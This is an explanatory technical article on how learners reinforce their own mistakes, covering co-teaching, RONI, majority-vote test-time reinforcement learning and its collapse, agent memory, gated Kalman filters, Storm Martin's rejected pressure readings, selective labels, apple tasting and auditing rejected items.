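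Selecting training data by confidence works better than one might expect, because networks usually learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize exceptions. Early in training, wrong labels tend to have a high loss, but so do correct labels on unusual examples. Suppose that out of 1,000 labels, 100 are wrong and 50 are correct labels for a rare breed the network hasn't learned yet. If the learner drops 100 of these 150 labels without distinguishing between the two groups, it will drop about 33 of the 50 rare-breed examples and keep about 33 wrong labels. The network then has fewer chances to learn the breed, so its loss on the remaining examples of it stays high.

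Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) proposed *Co-teaching* to weaken this feedback. Two networks train side by side from different random starting points. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest loss and passes them to the other to train on. If one network accepts a wrong label, its partner trains on that example, but the partner may not share the error and can leave the example out of its own selection.

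The protection weakens as the two networks become more alike. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) therefore had the networks choose only from examples on which their predictions differ. Even then, neither network has outside information about which labels are right. If every wolf in the data stands in snow, both networks can wrongly learn to identify wolves by the snow.

### Testing examples against trusted answers

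*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a method researchers first proposed to stop attackers from corrupting the training data of spam filters. The designer trains the learner with and without a suspicious example, compares the two versions' accuracy on held-out trusted examples, and discards the suspicious example if it lowers accuracy by more than a threshold. The threshold is based on the average negative impact of the examples in the training set.

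Suppose the network that has learned the snow rule receives a correctly labelled husky in snow. It gives "husky" a probability of 3%, so small-loss selection would probably reject the example. RONI does not use the network's confidence and accepts the example unless accuracy on the trusted photos falls. If the network labels another husky as a wolf with 97% confidence, a confidence threshold accepts the pseudo-label, but RONI can reject it because the trusted photos include correctly labelled huskies in snow.

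The trusted set has to include the cases where the network is wrong. If it contains no huskies in snow, RONI can't detect that mistake either. The set also has to be large, and the designer can't use the same examples for training. This is a serious drawback when only 500 examples have labels.

RONI is also slow and insensitive when used on one example at a time. Screening 1,000 candidates individually requires about 1,000 training runs, and changing the model's answer on one of 1,000 trusted examples moves accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. An attacker can exploit this insensitivity with examples that do little harm separately but cause errors together. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* reports that its attack, StingRay, can evade RONI this way and can also evade a variant that measures only the effect on the attacker's target.

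### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, so they need to know those answers in advance. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses a vote instead. The model samples 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label, which stands in for the correct answer. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model trains on the test questions but never sees their correct answers.

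The table shows accuracy before and after training. The first three tests are in mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
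| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Later work has confirmed gains of this size. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports that majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points over 42 combinations of model and test. The paper's own reward, which also uses calibrated confidence and can favour a minority answer, raised it by 21.7 points.

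Part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, correctly answered 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a suspiciously small difference. Training raised these figures to 71.2% and 39.2%, and cut the average length of its answers to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624. The untrained model may have known how to solve many of the easy problems but failed to finish its answers or present them properly.

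Zuo and colleagues also explain how a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and out of ten attempts, three give 5, one gives 7, and six each give a different wrong answer. 5 wins the vote. Those six attempts correctly earn nothing, so six of the ten rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, the initial vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

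That 92% is less reassuring than it looks. In the example, every rewarded answer is wrong, and the one correct answer gets no reward. The same must have happened on every AIME question where the vote was wrong, which was about 63% of the questions at the start.

### How agreement strengthens mistakes

Other methods skip the vote and reward a model directly for its confidence, for example for giving high probabilities to the tokens it writes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that rewards for agreement and for confidence both strengthen what the model already prefers. For the majority vote, the best response to the reward changes the odds that the model gives the popular answer as follows:

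$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. A real training step moves the model only part of the way to the formula's result. The formula looks like Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of $e^{1/\beta}$, but the "report" used as evidence is the model's own opinion, counted again at each step.

Suppose the multiplier is 2, a wrong answer has 40% of the votes, and the right answer has 35%. After four full updates, the wrong answer has 91% and the right answer has 5%. If the starting shares had been swapped, the right answer would have gained in the same way.

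Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between a sample that misses the model's favourite answer and a favourite answer that is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the probability that one attempt is right. The probability that a vote among $m$ attempts misses the favourite is at most

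$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

When a model takes a majority vote among $m$ of its own attempts at a question with two possible answers, the chance that the vote differs from the model's most common answer falls quickly as $m$ grows. But that answer is wrong whenever $\rho$, the model's accuracy per attempt, is below one half. If the model is right on 60% of attempts, a vote among 5 attempts is right 68% of the time and a vote among 65 is right about 95% of the time. If it is right on 40% of attempts, a vote among 5 is right 32% of the time and a vote among 65 about 5% of the time.

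Wang and colleagues make training more cautious when the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 settings, but it can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) weights votes by the model's confidence. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on two tests of only 30 problems each.

Average accuracy can improve even while the model gets worse at many questions. Suppose that on five of ten questions, the right answer has 60% of the votes, and on the other five, a wrong answer has 40% and the right answer has 30%. If training raises the most popular answer to each question to 100%, average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but the model never again gets the last five questions right. Agreement can also no longer help identify wrong answers, because it is now 100% on every question, whereas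 before training it was 60% where the most popular answer was right and 40% where it was wrong.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems across three models and two tests, and found that the models newly learned 0.7% of problems and got worse on 21.6%. The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. On MATH-500, it got worse on 53.8% of problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

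Lin and colleagues call the headline gains largely an illusion of learning. That seems too strong, because they count a problem as learned only if the model could not solve it before. Someone who needs one reliable answer benefits when a model goes from right 60% of the time to right every time.

Lin and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers, which is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority was still changing often, but only 3.3% after it had settled. Their remedy reduces rewards while the vote is unstable, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates on problems where a contested vote has settled. It cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But votes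 also settle when the model finds the right answer, so this measure can't distinguish a correct majority from a wrong one.

### When the gains last

Zuo et al. found that training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC to more than 20 percentage points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. A model could never beat its initial majority vote if training on each question affected only that question, so the most likely explanation is that training on some questions improves answers to others. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems where its highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two other problems.

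But the gains don't last indefinitely. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell even as its answers became more consistent. They adjusted the settings of five reward methods, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had earlier reported the same early success and risk of collapse.

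The type of reward affected how the models failed. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The models declined more slowly with majority voting.

In experiments by He and colleagues, training for 600 steps stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. In one experiment, they chose 32 problems where the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them, yet the model's scores on two other tests had improved. Better test scores therefore don't show that a model has learned the right answers to its training problems.

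The starting model matters too. Under the same training, the accuracy of the rewards fell to near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a related model that had already learned from worked solutions. He et al. propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with correct answers. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more. They say this test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, and measuring that requires correct answers.

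Early stopping, one of the remedies in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, can't rely on agreement to show when to stop, because agreement keeps rising during the collapse. A small set of questions with known answers can be used instead. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes a different approach. It compares answers across different views of the data and separates the source of the reward from the model being trained. These changes make training more stable, but a mistake that appears in every view will still be rewarded.

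A check that doesn't depend on popularity can correct such mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an external tool to check answers so that the wrong one can lose the vote. In some tasks the model can do the checking itself. A study by He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is much harder than checking a proposed solution. The model's judgements of its own solutions became less accurate around step 200, as training began to exploit their errors, but then recovered, and its real success rate kept rising. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both of the checking prompts tested, while the base model improved with only one.

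### Agents that store what they judge successful

Many agents save completed tasks and later retrieve similar ones as examples, so an agent can repeat its own mistakes even when its parameters don't change. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested four rules for saving tasks with an agent that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows success rates.

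| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks a language model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything gave worse results than saving nothing. The language-model judge improved results a lot on health records but worsened them on driving, where the initial memory contained only correct examples.

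The size of the memory shows how lenient the judge was. It admitted 1,781 of the 2,392 health-record tasks, but a success rate of 31.4% means that only about 750 tasks had succeeded. More than half of the records it admitted must therefore have been failures. In general,

$$\text{odds that a stored record is right} = \text{odds that the agent is right} \times \frac{P(\text{admit} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{admit} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

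The fraction is the judge's likelihood ratio. Here it was at most about 1.6, so the judge's approval was only weak evidence that a task had succeeded.

Stored errors spread because the agents tended to copy stored outputs. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. If the agent copies a mistake and the judge approves the result, the memory then contains two examples of the same mistake.

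Xiong and colleagues measured this effect in the driving agent by replacing the paths in its retrieved examples with correct ones. At first, the agent did better with the corrected examples under every rule for choosing which tasks to save. The gap grew as it completed more tasks when it saved everything or relied on the language-model judge, but closed when it saved only tasks that passed the check against the correct answer. Under that last rule, the agent's own records worked slightly better than the corrected ones after about 2,000 tasks.

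Deleting bad records later also requires good judgement. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against the correct answers, success in identifying network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the language-model judge assessed the results instead, success fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A judge that mistakes failures for successes can add bad examples to the memory and then delete good ones.

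Deleting an error can also leave its source in place. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes agents that derive general rules from records of their past work. When an agent acts on a wrong rule, it stores the results, and it can infer the rule again from those records even after someone deletes the rule. The paper proposes keeping the original records and their outcomes but discarding each inferred rule after one task. This prevents the agent from relying more and more on a bad rule in memory, but the agent still needs accurate outcomes. If it records a failed task as a success, it can draw the same wrong conclusion the next time it reads the record.

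## How can a learner find out that it is rejecting good evidence?

Engineers met this problem early, in the trackers that follow aircraft and spacecraft. A tracker predicts where an object will be, estimates how accurate that prediction is, and ignores any measurement too far from it. If it overestimates its accuracy, it ignores the measurements that would have corrected it. Engineers can usually detect this fault because the rejected measurements are still available to examine. Many other learners never see the evidence they missed unless they use extra resources to obtain it.

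### The Kalman filter and its gate

The standard tracker is the Kalman filter. Take the simplest case, an object on a line. The filter predicts the object's position and states a variance $P$ for the prediction, which is the average squared error it should have. A sensor then measures the position with error variance $R$. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the innovation, $\nu$. If both variances are correct and the errors are independent, the innovation has variance $S = P + R$. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

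$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + \frac{P}{P+R}\,\nu$$

The stated variance is the filter's self-estimated accuracy, and it also controls the gate. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, describe the usual test, which accepts a measurement if

$$\frac{\nu^2}{S} \le \text{threshold}.$$

If the errors are normally distributed, the left-hand side follows a chi-square distribution and is below 6.63 in 99% of cases. The test works the same way with several measured quantities, but the threshold is higher (9.21 for two). According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), such a gate keeps almost all true measurements and excludes most spurious ones. Keeping almost all true measurements depends on the filter's variances being right.

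Suppose $P$ and $R$ are both 1. Then $S$ is 2, and the filter accepts measurements within $\sqrt{6.63 \times 2}$, or 3.64 units, of its prediction. Now suppose the true variance of the prediction error is 25, so the prediction is typically off by 5 units instead of 1. The innovations then have a variance of 26, and the filter rejects about 47% of the measurements because their innovations are larger than 3.64 in magnitude, although nothing is wrong with the sensor.

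The filter also rejects the measurements that would help most. In this example, the prediction's typical error is 2.2 units when the filter accepts a measurement and 6.9 units when it rejects one. Even the accepted measurements help less than they should, because the filter moves its estimate only halfway towards them when it should move it 96% of the way.

### How a filter diverges

In a standard Kalman filter, the stated variance depends on the assumed noise levels and on which measurements the filter accepts, but not on the size of the innovations (the differences between measured and predicted values). A long run of large innovations therefore doesn't by itself increase the stated variance. When the estimate drifts away from the truth while the stated variance stays small, engineers say that the filter has diverged.

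Suppose the filter adds 0.5 to its variance at each step to allow for random movement, which keeps $P$ at 1 as long as it accepts every measurement. The object then starts to move at 2 units per step, which the filter's model doesn't allow for. If we ignore measurement noise, the next four predictions are off by 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 units. The gate rejects the fourth measurement, and from then on nothing corrects the filter.

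While the filter is rejecting measurements, the gate widens because the variance grows by 0.5 per step. But the object keeps moving, so the error grows by 2 units per step, much faster than the gate widens. The gate therefore never becomes wide enough to accept the measurements. After ten rejections the prediction is off by 23.75 units, and the gate accepts only measurements within 6.8 units of the prediction. If the object had instead jumped 10 units and stopped, the filter would have started accepting measurements again after 27 rejections, and its estimate would then have moved 94% of the way to the new position.

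A designer can make the variance grow faster during rejections. If it grew by 2 per step, the filter would recover from the jump after seven rejections instead of 27, but it would also start accepting a broken sensor's readings sooner.

Divergence can have ordinary causes. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that a camera image that takes time to process shows where a vehicle was earlier, so a filter that ignores the delay may reject an accurate measurement. Carpenter and D'Souza warn that nobody can guarantee that the filters used in spaceflight, which approximate curved relationships by straight lines, will not diverge. They suggest resetting the variance and keeping the estimate when a filter has started rejecting measurements because its variance is too small but its estimate still seems sound. They also recommend a switch that lets operators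 force the filter to use a measurement that fails the test.

### Tests that include the rejected measurements

For a single measured quantity, $\nu^2/S$ should average 1 over many measurements. The table shows what a monitor would find in the example, calculated from the normal distribution.

| True variance of the prediction (stated as 1) | Share rejected | Average of ν²/S, accepted only | Average of ν²/S, all measurements |
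|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.92 | 1 |
| 25 | 47% | 2.1 | 13 |
| 100 | 72% | 2.2 | 50.5 |

The accepted measurements can hint that something is wrong, but they barely show how bad the filter is. Their average can't go above 2.2, however large the error, because the gate has removed every large innovation. The average over all measurements and the share rejected both show how large the error is.

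A filter with the right variances can come to reject too many good measurements if it is tuned only on the ones it accepts. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Barak Or, 2025) describes a simulated tracker that measured two quantities and had a gate set to accept 95% of good measurements. The test statistic should average 2 over all measurements, but it averages only 1.685 over the accepted ones. Tuning the filter to bring the accepted average up to 2 therefore gave a noise variance only 0.80 times the true value. This narrowed the gate, which then rejected 9% of good measurements. Tuning to 1.685 instead gave 1.04 times the true variance, and the gate rejected 6%.

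In the same simulations, a gate made tracking less accurate when there were no bad measurements to reject. The typical position error was 3.3 units without a gate and 5.4, give or take 1.1, with a gate and correct noise settings. The 1.1 margin is about 60 times as wide as the ungated filter's, which suggests that a few runs lost track of the object altogether.

Consistency tests can't show which of two parties is wrong, because an innovation measures only the disagreement between them. The 90% agent and the 80% source from earlier sections should disagree on 26% of yes-or-no questions. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the first 100. That is too many to be luck, but it could equally mean that the agent is right only 67% of the time or that the source is right only 62.5% of the time. The agent learns that one of its two estimates is wrong, but needs other evidence to find out which.

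### A storm that the gate removed

Weather centres estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining a short forecast with new observations, and they reject observations that differ too much from the forecast. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, describe how this check treated pressure readings from Storm Martin, which reached the French coast on 27 December 1999. The check was part of ERA-Interim, a later reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The forecast had the storm too weak and in the wrong place, so the check rejected most of the readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hectopascals (hPa). An analysis by hand showed that all the French readings were correct.

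ECMWF's old rule treated outliers as gross errors unrelated to the weather. Such errors would be spread evenly over all large differences from the forecast. Tavolato and Isaksen plotted 18 months of these differences, including those for rejected observations, and found that the number of observations kept falling as the difference grew. Most outliers therefore still contained information. When they plotted only the observations that the system had used, the differences looked close to a normal distribution because the old rule had removed the rest, so someone who saw only this plot would have thought the rule was justified.

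The exception was a period of about three months in 2007, when reports from Chinese aircraft gave temperatures above zero as below zero. The plot for those reports did have a nearly flat tail, so the shape of the rejected data can help separate real errors from correct but surprising data.

### Soft weighting

ECMWF replaced the old rule with a soft weight based on the Huber loss. Let $x$ be the difference between observation and forecast, in standard deviations, and let $c$ be a cut-off that the designers fit to each type of observation:

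$$\rho(x) = \begin{cases} x^2 & \text{if } |x| \le c \\ 2c|x| - c^2 & \text{if } |x| > c \end{cases}$$

The system searches for the atmospheric state with the lowest total loss, so each observation influences the result in proportion to the slope of its loss. With a squared loss, an observation 10 standard deviations away has ten times the influence of one that is 1 away, whereas with the Huber loss and $c = 1$ they have equal influence. Because no single outlier could distort the result much, ECMWF was able to widen the hard gate from about 5 standard deviations to about 15.

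Under the new rule, every pressure reading on the map for Martin received at least 16% of its full weight, and the storm's centre moved west to the position the readings indicated. The new rule also corrected a European forecast from June 2008 that had failed after the gate rejected aircraft and balloon observations over North America, most of them only just outside the limits. The gate was not the main problem for Lothar, a storm that struck the day before Martin. The lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa. The old rule produced a minimum of 978.0 and the new one 976.9, while a finer grid lowered it to 974.3. In a three-month trial, the new rule brought a small average improvement in the northern hemisphere and none in the southern.

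Soft weights can also let in errors that a hard gate would stop. An Antarctic weather station reported pressures that were wrong by a nearly constant 18 hPa, probably because someone had recorded its altitude incorrectly. The old gate would have rejected these reports, but some fell just inside the wider one and received small weights. Because the station repeated nearly the same error every hour, the effects of these reports added up, and within a few rounds of analysis they had moved the forecast about 8 hPa towards the false value. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed the problem only because they had another analysis for comparison.

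*Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) uses a different soft gate for some of its measurements. If the test statistic exceeds its 99% threshold, the filter multiplies the assumed measurement noise by the ratio of the statistic to the threshold. Applied to the 10-unit jump above, this rule reduces the error to 1.9 units after four measurements, while the hard gate was still rejecting everything after 26. If a sensor failure had caused the same jump, the soft gate would have followed the false readings just as quickly.

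### Keeping rejected items

A learner can reduce this risk by keeping what it rejects and reconsidering the items together, since two reports can together change an answer that neither would change alone. Suppose four sensors each read 6 units above the filter's prediction, well outside the gate. Each sensor fails 1% of the time, and a failed sensor gives a random reading within a range of 100 units. With $P$ and $R$ both equal to 1, a single such reading is 74% likely to come from a failed sensor, so rejecting it is reasonable. Considered together, the four readings make it more than 99% likely that all four sensors are working, because four failed sensors would almost never give the same reading. The prediction is therefore almost certainly wrong.

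A gate that tests each reading separately and deletes those it rejects will delete all four and never make this comparison. Weather centres make a similar comparison with a "buddy check", which tests neighbouring observations against each other. Tavolato and Isaksen report that an adaptive buddy check had the same effect on the analysis of Martin as their soft weights.

Agreement among the four readings adds no support if they are copies of one reading. This happened with the Antarctic station, when each new report repeated the same mistake but looked like more support.

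### Selective labels

The filter at least sees the measurements it rejects. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, an example that *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses to introduce the selective-labels problem. In the notation of *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the true outcome is $Y^*$ and the decision $D$ is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The learner observes

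$$Y = \begin{cases} Y^* & \text{if } D = 1 \\ \text{nothing} & \text{if } D = 0. \end{cases}$$

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long known about a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients they already suspect of having a disease, the results can misrepresent how well the doctors recognize it.

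Suppose a learner receives 10,000 items and accepts 8,000, of which 7,600 turn out to be good. It was right about those 7,600 and about any bad items among the 2,000 it rejected. Anywhere from none to all of the rejected items could be bad, so its overall accuracy is between 76% and 96%. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range. A later check can find a wrong pseudo-label because it stays in the training data, but a good item that the learner discards leaves no sign of the mistake.

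The learner might try to estimate the missing outcomes from similar items that it accepted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which an approach like this can produce a definite answer. Among items with the same recorded features, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of item must have some chance of acceptance. A judge deciding on bail may break the first condition by using information that isn't in the file. A hard confidence gate breaks the second because it never accepts items on the wrong side of the threshold. Anything the learner concludes about those items is extrapolation, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes will not necessarily be correct.

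### Apple tasting

Accepting a few items at random gives every item some chance of acceptance. Helmbold and colleagues (2000) studied how often a learner should do this, using a model called apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) develops the model further. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. A spam filter is in much the same position if users never look in the spam folder.

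Suppose a learner that always found out the answer would taste at most $M_+$ rotten apples and discard at most $M_-$ good ones before it had learned to tell them apart. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into an apple-tasting learner whose expected number of mistakes over $T$ apples is at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. Suppose that, with a small probability $p$, the learner tastes an apple it would otherwise discard. It then tastes at most about $pT$ extra rotten apples. Each time the learner is wrong about good apples, it discards about $1/p$ of them on average before a random taste reveals the mistake, and this happens at most $M_-$ times. The total, $pT + M_-/p$, is smallest when $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T M_-}$.

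For example, let $M_+$ be 20, $M_-$ be 4 and $T$ be 10,000. The learner should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise discard, and it makes at most 420 mistakes on average, compared with 24 for a learner that always finds out the answer. Over a million apples, it should taste 0.2% of those it would otherwise discard. The limit rises to 4,020 mistakes, but falls from 4.2% of all apples to 0.4%.

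Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes depends heavily on what the learner has to find. If all kinds of apple but one are good, the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake. If only one kind is good, it has to keep sampling apples that are probably rotten, and its mistakes grow with the square root of $T$. For some sets of possible rules, the share of mistakes stays high whatever method the learner uses. For noisy outcomes, where no rule is perfect, they give a method that always keeps some chance of tasting. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the theory to learners that choose the order in which they examine the apples.

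### Selective sampling

In selective sampling, the learner can request an outcome whatever it decided, for example by asking an expert about a document it rejected. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) studies a learner that combines the predictions of several experts and requests each outcome with probability $q$. The learner divides each loss it observes by $q$. When $q$ is 0.1, each observed loss counts ten times, which makes up on average for the nine that the learner didn't see.

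The guarantee is about regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. If the experts' predictions vary enough, the learner can request only a fraction of the outcomes and keep the limit on its expected regret within a constant factor of what it would be if it requested them all.

Other methods choose which outcomes to request. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) lists several that request an outcome when the learner is close to undecided or when its experts disagree. The guarantee in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) depends on how many cases are so close that even the best possible predictor would be unsure. Such methods request fewer outcomes, but they are poorly suited to finding overconfidence, because being confidently wrong does not trigger a request. The random requests in the first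 method can still reveal overconfidence, provided that $q$ never becomes too small.

### Auditing the rejected items

An audit is the simplest form of paid feedback. The learner, or its designer, picks some rejected items at random and checks them against the truth. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of the 2,000 rejected items above and finds that 15 are good. The estimated share of good items is 15/50, or 30%, with a 95% margin of error of

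$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{50}} = 0.127,$$

or about 13 percentage points. The learner has probably rejected between 350 and 850 good items, and its overall accuracy is between 87% and 93%. Fifty checks have narrowed a range of 20 points to about 5. Halving the margin again would take about 200 checks.

The 30% is the share of rejected items that were good. The learner accepted 7,600 good items and rejected about 600, so it lost about 7% of the good items it received.

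A 30% error rate does not by itself mean that the gate is too strict. If accepting a bad item does as much harm as accepting a good one does good, the learner is right to reject a group in which 70% of the items are bad. The auditor has to compare the result with what the learner expected. If the learner's confidence implied that only 5% of the rejected items were good, the auditor should have found two or three good items, and the chance of finding 15 or more would be less than one in a million. The learner is then overconfident, even if rejecting the whole group was the better choice.

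The next step is to check whether the 15 good items have something in common. For example, one source might have supplied 16 of the sampled items, 12 of them good. The learner should then probably accept evidence from that source, although it needs a fresh sample to confirm the pattern. Items on which relaxing the gate would change the learner's answer deserve extra checks.

An audit can mislead in several ways:

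- The sample isn't random. If the auditor checks only borderline rejections, the share of good items will probably look too high.
- The sample is too small for rare cases. Finding no good items among 50 still allows for a rate of up to about 6%, or 120 of the 2,000.
- The auditor makes mistakes. If it judges 90% of good items and 90% of bad items correctly, a reported 30% corresponds to a true share of (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 25%.
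- The auditor shares the learner's errors. A second copy of the same model will tend to reject the same good items.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies have different requirements and miss different errors. Drift detection here means watching for a change in how often, or by how much, new items disagree with the learner.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Soft weighting | A realistic idea of how often large errors occur | Many wrong reports with the same cause |
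| Keeping rejected items | Storage, and knowledge of which sources are independent | A single good item with nothing to support it |
| Drift detection | A record of all disagreements, including rejected items | A fault that was there from the start, and which side is wrong |
| Random acceptance | Feedback after acceptance, and tolerance for some bad items | Rare kinds of good item |
| Independent checks | A source of truth that doesn't depend on the learner | Errors that the check shares with the learner |

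Drift detection takes so little computation that it can run all the time. In the scalar example, the average of $\nu^2/S$ over 50 measurements should be between about 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of cases, so an average of 13 would be clearly abnormal. The alarm can then trigger an audit, which takes more work but can show whether the learner or the source is wrong. Random acceptance is necessary when nobody can learn the outcome without accepting the item, as with loans, but it is a bad choice when one wrong acceptance could do serious harm.

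The hardest requirement to meet is keeping the check independent of the estimate it tests. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend that a spacecraft keep a backup prediction of its orbit that new measurements don't alter, so that it can compare the filter's estimate with one the filter hasn't influenced. But the backup becomes less accurate with time, and on long missions engineers usually have to restart it from the filter's current estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the backup starts with the same error. Carpenter and D'Souza also suggest comparing the filter's estimate with the position that a satellite-navigation receiver calculates on its own, which doesn't inherit the filter's mistakes.
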